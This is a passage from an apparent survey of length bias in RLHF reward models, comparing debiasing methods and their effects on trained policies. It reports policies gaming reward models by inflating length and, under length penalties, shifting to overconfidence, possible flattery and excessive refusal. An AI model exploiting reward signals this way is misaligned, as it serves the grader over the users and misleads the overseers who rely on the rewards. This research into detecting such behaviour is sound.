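Part of a reward model's preference for length may be correct, because longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for. The repairs described so far mostly treat the effect of length on the reward as an error, but removing all of it would also remove information about quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for reducing length bias but leaves open whether people's preferences are uncorrelated with length. It notes that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for more detail.

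Whether length is a spurious feature depends on which other features a researcher measures. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. Suppose an answer's quality depends only on how many relevant facts it contains, and longer answers contain more of them. Length is spurious if the researcher counts those facts, but not if the only other measured feature is politeness, because length is then the best available sign of how many facts there are.

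### Detail and padding

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the information in an answer from its other qualities, such as correctness and consistency. They had GPT-4 answer the same instructions in several styles and judge each version against its ordinary answers. Pasting the ordinary answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

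The result suggests that length helps when it adds new information, but GPT-4 judged the answers, not people. The measure of information, conditional entropy, also rises with the number of words, so comparing detailed and concise answers cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of length. Repeating a whole answer is a crude form of padding, and a judge could penalize it while still rewarding subtler kinds. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 preferred a very long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred the shorter one.

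### Rewriting an answer at another length

A more direct test compares two versions of the same answer that differ only in length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o make answers longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o still made other changes, such as correcting typos, and correcting typos raised the reward whether the answer got longer or shorter. The researchers therefore had each answer rewritten twice, first to the opposite length and then back, and compared the two rewrites. Both have passed through GPT-4o, so the effect of corrected typos cancels.

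The paper gives eight randomly chosen examples, scored by ArmoRM, the model that labelled most of the Skywork pairs. The rewards range from about 0.08 to 0.17. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when one of the two versions is the original text, and the difference is 0.002 when both are rewrites. Eight examples are too few for an estimate, but in the full results for several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that apparent length bias may be "mainly an artifact" of such comparisons.

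The proof that double rewriting works assumes that a rewrite's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit. That is plausible for typos but doubtful for length, because a language model tends to add details when asked to lengthen an answer and drop them when asked to shorten it. The measured effect of length therefore includes the effect of those details.

### Asking people about the longer version

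Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. They magnified length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, one at a time. Four reward models trained on Skywork version 0.2 scored both versions of each answer, and three people chose between the two versions.

The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while the majority of the three people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. A reward model that ignored length would choose the longer version about half the time, which is still more often than these people did. The gap therefore comes more from people's dislike of the longer versions than from a strong preference for them in the reward models.

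The paper's most prominent correlations are averages over all five features. The magnified feature had a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. These figures aren't results for length alone, especially since reward models and people disagreed most on jargon and vagueness.

People's majority votes on individual length edits were also unreliable. After Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and three-way splits, 89 of 100 pairs remained. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% implies a unanimous vote on only 14 of them, about as many as random voting would produce. Overall, though, people clearly preferred shorter versions, with a majority choosing the shorter one in 59 pairs and the longer one in 30.

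The edits also changed more than length. In one short answer, exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol, all in one laborious sentence. It is more informative but harder to read. People who reject it may dislike the style, and a reward model may score it higher because of the added facts.

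To reduce the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answer in 1,000 training pairs and trained the reward models further on those pairs. The models then scored the longer version higher about 45% of the time, a drop of 15.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 29.7). Their disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Their average RewardBench accuracy hardly changed.

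Training on the new pairs makes a reward model score lengthened answers lower, whatever the prompt. If the lengthened answer is the longer one in nearly every pair, penalizing length reduces the loss, just as rewarding length does on ordinary data. Here the training brought the reward models closer to people's choices only because people mostly preferred the shorter version. On questions that need a long answer, the same training could move the models away from what people prefer.

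### One preference for all prompts, or one for each

Suppose half of a dataset's prompts ask for explanations and half for single facts. The longer answer wins 90% of the time on explanations and 30% of the time on facts, so it wins 60% of all comparisons. The table shows how well a reward model could do by using length in each of three ways, if it gives the longer answer the advantage that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss.

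| Use of length | Accuracy on explanations | Accuracy on facts | Overall accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| The same advantage everywhere (0.41) | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.673 |
| An advantage for each kind of prompt (2.20 and −0.85) | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.468 |

A uniform preference for longer answers is better than none on average but wrong for most of the factual questions. Removing it lowers accuracy by 10 points, while letting it depend on the prompt raises accuracy by 20, so the drop doesn't show that the uniform preference was sound. A preference for length can be correct if it varies with the prompt, but a reward model with such a preference could still favor longer explanations that add nothing.

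### Restoring length where the prompt calls for it

Bu and colleagues built a reward model around this idea. It has three outputs, which combine into one score:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x)\,l(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is meant to measure quality apart from length, $l$ measures length, and $g$ depends only on the prompt and sets how much length should count. Suppose the shorter answer's $q$ is higher by 0.5 and the longer answer's $l$ is higher by 1. With $g = 0.2$ the shorter answer scores 0.3 higher overall, and with $g = 0.8$ the longer one does.

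During training, the Bradley-Terry loss applies to the combined score and to $q$ and $l$ separately. Further terms push $q$'s correlation with length towards zero and $l$'s upwards, and discourage the two outputs from using the same directions in the model's internal representation. None of this forces $g$ to differ between prompts, and a constant $g$ would bring back the fixed bonus for length.

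On WebGPT, Bu and colleagues compared the adaptive model with the ordinary and balanced versions of Vicuna-7B described earlier, and with a model that has separate outputs for quality and length. They called test pairs with longer winners "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral". The last column of the table averages the accuracies on the two groups, so a model gains no advantage by favoring the larger group.

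| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer answer chosen | Errors, shorter answer chosen | Accuracy, groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 58.2% |
| Balanced lengths | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.2% |
| Two heads, length head discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 61.5% |

Two-head separation, like length balancing, more than doubled the error rate on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer. Bu and colleagues take this as evidence that these methods suppress a legitimate preference, but they grouped the pairs by which answer won, not by what the prompt asked for. Any method that weakens a preference for length will raise the error rate where the longer answer won and lower it where the shorter one won. A reward model that ignored length and judged content with 60% accuracy would be wrong on 40%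 of each group, close to the results for the two debiasing methods. Much of the ordinary model's low error rate on pairs where the longer answer won therefore came from its length bias.

A better test would be to classify prompts by whether they call for a long answer before looking at the answers, though the classification isn't always obvious. Bu and colleagues give "Explain to me like I'm five" as a request that calls for a long answer, but it could just as well call for a simple one.

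With equal weighting, the adaptive method's accuracy is 3.3 points above the ordinary model's, so its improvement does not come from exploiting the skew. It still makes more errors when the shorter answer won than when the longer one did, which suggests a remaining preference for longer answers, even though the correlation between its rewards and length is only −0.02.

The adaptive method's advantage over ordinary training appeared in only one of four further comparisons, two on other datasets and two with other base models. With Llama-3-8B, for instance, its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary training. It was more accurate than both debiasing methods in all four comparisons.

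To check whether $g$ responds to the prompt, Bu and colleagues used questions from four subject areas of SHP, including baking and legal advice. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Across the four areas, the adaptive model's sensitivity to length followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than the ordinary or two-head model's did. This is the most direct evidence that the method adapts, but it covers only four areas, and the edits may also have changed the answers' content.

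The team also trained policies with PPO. Training with the ordinary reward model increased the average answer length from 198 to 261, while the adaptive one increased it to 228 and the balanced one reduced it to 125. GPT-4o rated the adaptive policy's answers better than the ordinary policy's in 37% of comparisons and worse in 28%, with the rest ties. The balanced policy won 25% and lost 45%.

The percentages within each group of prompts are all even, which would fit a test on 50 prompts per group. With 100 prompts in total, 37 wins against 28 losses could easily be due to chance. The choice of judge also matters, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length was one of the features on which language-model judges, including GPT-4o, differed most from people. A preference for long answers could help explain why the balanced policy lost, but it cannot explain why the adaptive policy won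 more often than the ordinary policy, which wrote longer answers.

### Separating content from length in the training data

Kim and colleagues leave the form of the reward model alone and create training pairs that are meant to vary only one thing. They took 50,000 pairs from RLHFlow's collection in which the chosen answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini edit the answers in two ways:

- To change length and keep the content, it added or removed filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, paraphrased the text, or changed its format.
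- To change content and keep the length, it removed details, substituted other facts, or elaborated on some points.

This produced about 945,000 edited pairs. A classifier checked whether each edit had changed the intended property and rejected only about 1% of them. The researchers had trained it on labels for the kind of edit they requested, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence that the edits succeeded.

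Edits that change only length can test whether length decided a reward model's preference. Suppose the model prefers a 300-word answer A to a 100-word answer B. GPT-4o-mini condenses A to 100 words, and the reward model compares the result with B. If most such comparisons reverse the original preference, Kim and colleagues conclude that length had decided it. With OpenLLaMA-3B as the reward model, this happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%). However, an unreliable reward model may change its preference after any rewording. Testing paraphrases that keep both content and length would show how many of the reversals have nothing to do with length.

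For each pair that fails the test, the training data include a comparison in which B beats the condensed A. They also include comparisons in which the original answer beats an equally long version with worse content. The final set has 412,286 pairs.

In the first kind of comparison, Kim and colleagues assume that A's extra length added no quality, so the condensed A is as good as the original and B must be better than both. But the dataset labels A as better than B. If condensing A removed a useful caveat, the original could be better than B and the condensed version worse. The new label comes from the change in the reward model's preference, and no person has confirmed it.

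The retrained model's 49% agreement with people who preferred a clearly shorter answer is also hard to interpret. A reward model that ignores length should score above 50% on these pairs if it can distinguish good answers from bad ones by their content. This one barely beat guessing on RewardBench, so it may have lost its preference for length without learning to make that distinction. The test also contains no pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, and Bu and colleagues found that debiasing increased errors on such pairs.

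Full retraining appears to have slightly reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2. Kim and colleagues report an average of 25.0% for the ordinary reward model and 27.6% after full retraining, but the ordinary model's five domain scores average 29.3%.

The policies did much better than these scores suggest. PPO with the two fully trained reward models produced answers about half as long, on average, as PPO with the ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval, the raw win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.5% to 31–33%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 36–37%. Shorter answers alone cannot explain these gains, because a policy trained with a two-head reward model wrote equally short answers and had a raw win rate of only 11.3%. At least for this three-billion-parameter policy, much of the extra length was not improving the answers.

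### Holding correctness fixed

Mathematics is a cleaner test because a researcher can check the answer independently of its length. Fein and colleagues varied the length of solutions to grade-school problems and measured how often reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. They allow rewards to correlate with length overall, but length should make no difference once correctness is the same, so that a wrong solution cannot win just by being wordier. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favored wordy solutions, while some leading recent models penalized them.

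This standard is harder to apply to an essay on the causes of a war. Removing relevant details to shorten the essay makes it worse, so a researcher would first have to decide which details the prompt called for.

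## Subtracting length from the reward, and what the policy does next

A developer can correct the score for length instead of changing the training data. The crudest correction subtracts a fixed number of points per word. This is accurate only if going from 50 to 150 words adds the same undeserved bonus as going from 1,050 to 1,150. The developer also has to choose the number of points, and too small a penalty leaves some of the bias, while too large a penalty makes the score favor short answers.

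Chen, Zhu and colleagues made an early attempt to learn the correction in 2024 with ODIN, which Bu and colleagues later compared with their adaptive model. ODIN has two heads, one for quality and one for length. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the sum of their outputs, and reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output. Additional loss terms push the linear correlation between the quality output and length towards zero, but the output could still depend on length nonlinearly, for example by giving higher scores to answers of medium length.

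*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* replaces the straight line with a curve. The method trains an ordinary reward model, fits a small network to the relationship between its rewards and answer length, and uses the fitted curve to correct the reward model. A curve can capture a bonus that rises steeply and then levels off, which a straight line would correct too little in one range and too much in another.

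### Subtracting the average reward at each length

A correction can also work on finished scores, without any further training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each reward is the sum of a true score and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they collect many scored answers and calculate the reward that an answer of a given length typically receives. Their main method, locally weighted regression, fits a line to the answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then refits the line several times with less weight on outliers. With $\hat r(\ell)$ as the typical reward at length $\ell$, the corrected reward gap is

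$$\hat\Delta = \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big].$$

Suppose the typical reward is 2.0 at 100 words and 3.2 at 300 words. For one prompt, a 300-word answer scores 3.5 and a 100-word answer scores 2.6. The longer answer leads by 0.9, but the typical lead at these lengths is 1.2. Subtracting the typical lead gives a corrected gap of −0.3, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

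This correction is right only if answers of every length have the same true score on average, as Huang and colleagues assume. If 300-word answers are 0.5 points better on average than 100-word ones, only 0.7 of the 1.2 points is bias, and the longer answer should still score 0.2 higher. The regression cannot separate bias from the real difference in quality, so it removes both, even on prompts where the user wants a long answer.

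The method corrects 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. It raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. When Huang and colleagues used corrected rewards to label preference pairs for DPO, the length-controlled win rate improved in all four combinations of policy and reward model they tested. The correction helped more with reward models that favored length more strongly.

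### Length in current reward models

Fein and colleagues remove length from a reward model's internal representation instead of its final score. They take correct solutions to mathematics problems in a concise and a verbose version, average the representation $h$ over each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. The correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

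$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The correction changes the score by $-(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$, where $w$ is the vector of weights that turns $h$ into a score. The factor $p\cdot h$ measures how strongly the model represents the answer as verbose, and $w\cdot p$ measures how much the score depends on that. If $w$ gives the verbosity direction $p$ no weight, the correction leaves the score unchanged.

One direction appears to capture most of the information about length. In the four recent reward models that Fein and colleagues examined, a linear classifier separated verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly. After they removed a single direction, the classifier's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) fell to between 0.51 and 0.66 in the three larger models and to 0.77 in the smallest.

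For their test on grade-school mathematics, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem they kept an incorrect solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), and had the model expand the correct one (477 words). The table shows how often each correct version scored higher than the incorrect solution. It also gives two correlations between reward and length, one across all answers in RewardBench 2 and one among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt.

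| Reward model | Correct solution wins | Lengthened correct solution wins | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

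The old DeBERTa model could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually picked the correct solution when that one was much longer. The four recent models instead became 7 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was much longer. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to developers overcorrecting when they curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

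However, the direction of the bias depends on the test. All three Skywork models penalized longer mathematical solutions but slightly favored longer answers to AlpacaEval's more open-ended instructions. A length correction that reduces the bias on one kind of prompt could therefore make it worse on another. Length may not fully explain the mathematics results, because the rewriting model was told to be "much more verbose" and could have added mistakes or clumsy explanations.

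Removing the verbosity direction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on the lengthened solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed its accuracy on the ordinary ones. This improvement does not rule out that the model was reacting to clumsiness, because Fein and colleagues derived the direction from the same kind of rewrites. The average RewardBench 2 score of the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

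### A curve fitted across different prompts

Another weakness of the regression method is that it fits one curve to answers from many prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the prompt-only term $b(x)$ free, so prompts that call for long answers may happen to have high scores. This will then appear in the curve as length bias.

The table shows two prompts, one for a fact and one for an explanation. Within each prompt, the reward does not depend on the response's length. For simplicity, the fit is a straight line.

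| Prompt | Words | Reward | Fitted reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 50 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fact | 150 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 350 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 450 | 4 | 4.3 | −0.3 |

Across all four answers, the corrected reward has no correlation with length. But within each prompt, the shorter answer now scores 0.9 points higher, so the correction has introduced a bias. A local curve can have the same problem when it covers many prompts whose answers overlap in length.

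Something like this happened in a best-of-64 experiment that both Fein et al. and *Reward Bias Substitution* report. The two papers share authors, so their matching figures count as one piece of evidence. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of the five reward models selected the highest-scoring one before and after correction. On AlpacaEval, the regression cut the absolute correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037 on average. The table shows the correlation within prompts and the length-controlled win rate of the answers selected after correction against those selected before.

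| Reward model | Correlation: original | After regression | After removing the direction | Win rate: regression | Win rate: direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
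| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The regression reversed the sign of the correlation in all three Skywork models, and in three of the four recent models it left the correlation further from zero than before. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so these are the correlations that affect it.

On GSM8K, the regression pushed the recent models' correlations in the opposite direction, from between −0.02 and 0.03 to between 0.07 and 0.15. A plausible reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. The fitted curve would then fall with length, and subtracting it would raise the scores of long answers relative to short ones.

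The effects on quality were mostly small. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.1% to 61.2% with the regression, almost entirely because of a 3.6-point drop for the AllenAI model. Removing the verbosity direction raised the average to 62.8%, but that gain came from the obsolete DeBERTa model alone. The same correction brought the AllenAI model's correlation with length close to zero, yet gave that model the worst win rate in the table.

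The comparison somewhat favors the direction method. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built the direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt, so it reflects differences within prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and length before fitting the curve would give the regression the same advantage. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends centering corrections by prompt, but the experiment had no centered regression.

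These results need not contradict the improvements Huang and colleagues found. If a reward model has a strong length bias, the curve mostly measures that bias, and subtracting the curve helps. In recent models with only a weak length bias within prompts, the curve can mostly reflect differences between prompts.

### How far length grows in training

A weak preference within prompts can still have a large effect once a policy trains against it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group average:

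$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

The policy then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The subtraction cancels the prompt-only term $b(x)$ but not a bonus for length.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with the Skywork V2 reward model built on Llama 8B. The average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In the best-of-64 experiment, the same reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length within prompts, so length accounted for less than 2% of the variation in reward. The answers in that experiment came from a different policy, but the contrast shows that a small correlation before training is a poor guide to how long the policy's answers will become.

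The benchmark score also rose, from 77.2 to 90.6, so the longer answers could have been better because they contained more. To test whether the length was necessary, the team multiplied the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ is 0.33. The score reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, almost exactly the original length. At least on this benchmark, the policy did not need the extra thousand tokens. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO nearly tripled the length of AlpacaEval answers, from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

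The team prefers multiplication to subtracting a penalty because a subtracted penalty rewards brevity equally in good and bad answers. With multiplication, halving an answer of average length raises a reward of 0.9 from 0.68 to 0.77, but a reward of 0.1 only from 0.075 to 0.086. A policy therefore gains little from shortening a wrong answer. This benefit disappears when all answers in a group have the same quality score, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels that shared score and length alone determines which answers GRPO reinforces.

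### A length penalty that cost accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* tests what else changes when a length penalty shortens answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO with the same Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per hundred tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA, where each policy also had to state the probability that its answer was correct. The AUC in the table is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one.

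| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy gave shorter answers and was more confident but less often correct. Its confidence also became less useful for telling which answers were correct. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty must have caused them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

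The paper calls this reward bias substitution: the policy stops exploiting one irrelevant feature and starts exploiting another. Hedging may link the two features. A length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" because they take up tokens, and reward models already give lower scores to answers that contain them. Fein and colleagues found that adding such a phrase to the correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and by 27.1 points for the model used in this training.

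Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the stronger one, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The penalty may simply have made the policy worse at answering open questions and, as a side effect, slightly more confident. The researchers did not test whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident, which would be more direct evidence of substitution. They also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy too.

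The damage probably varied a lot between runs. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty is 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions adds an error of less than 2 percentage points, so most of that range must come from differences between the four seeds.

The stronger penalty, 8, also made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Reinforcement learning without a penalty had lengthened them by only 12 tokens, perhaps because answers could not exceed 256 tokens during training. The penalty of 4 brought the length back to about where it started, and the accompanying drop in accuracy, from 0.56 to 0.52, could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against pushing answers below their original length than against removing the growth caused by training.

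It also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The penalty was fixed in advance rather than estimated from the reward model, so the regression and the direction method might behave differently. The best-of-64 experiment did not measure confidence or other features besides length in the selected answers.

A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people who had described a conflict and whom other readers had judged at fault. The answers that endorsed the person's behavior were 125 characters shorter on average. After GRPO, the policies did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. But abandoning a correct answer is a different kind of sycophancy from endorsing someone's behavior, so this result does not rule out an increase in flattery.

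*Reward Bias Substitution* also cites Miao and colleagues, who trained three larger policies using PPO with a length penalty. Win rates still declined late in training, and the policies became overly cautious and refused too often. The evidence about refusals is qualitative and includes no measured comparison with training without the penalty.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

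Even a better benchmark might not have revealed the problem before training. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved elsewhere, because the effect of a correction depends on how length relates to other features in the particular policy's answers.

In a version of the paper's example, each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all measured in standard deviations. Only quality matters, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length from the sum and leaves confidence and quality. On the test set, the three features are unrelated.

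Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1$ shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward among the starting policy's answers. Removing length from the reward therefore changes every other feature's average by minus its correlation with length. The table shows the result for four starting policies.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
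|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a shift in confidence |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so any score based only on them is too. This holds even if the benchmark's makers know the true quality of every test answer. Adding more test answers or categories does not help, because the missing information is about the policy.

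The proof shows that benchmark scores can fail to distinguish these outcomes, but the scores can still be informative. RewardBench 2 scores, for example, predict best-of-N results well. The proof also applies only when the test answers differ from the policy's own. If they come from the starting policy, a developer can estimate the trained policy's behavior by giving high-reward answers more weight. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

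### Measuring the policy before and after a correction

The paper also proves that two measurements on the policy are enough to distinguish the outcomes. A developer trains one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then compares their true quality and their averages on every irrelevant feature. This result is nearly true by definition, because the paper defines the outcomes by changes in these same quantities. In practice, nobody can measure true quality directly on most prompts, and nobody has a complete list of irrelevant features, so a developer can show at most that the bias did not move to any feature on the list.

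For practical use, the paper recommends best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two starting policies from different model families. The list of features should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report how much a correction changes the spread of the rewards. Halving every reward preserves the rankings but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty, so a correction can change the policy merely by shrinking the rewards.

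If quality falls, the developer should try the correction at partial strength. An improvement at a lower strength means the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing information about quality, as it would when longer answers really are better.

None of the 30 published methods surveyed in the paper reports all the evidence needed to show that a bias is gone. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including the regression and direction methods, which are counted because of the best-of-64 experiment. Another twelve report better policies but do not measure enough other features, and the remaining thirteen do not measure the policy's true quality. None measured the resulting policy's confidence. The paper itself introduced this standard, so the survey shows only that the earlier methods' published results leave substitution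 possible, not that the methods failed.
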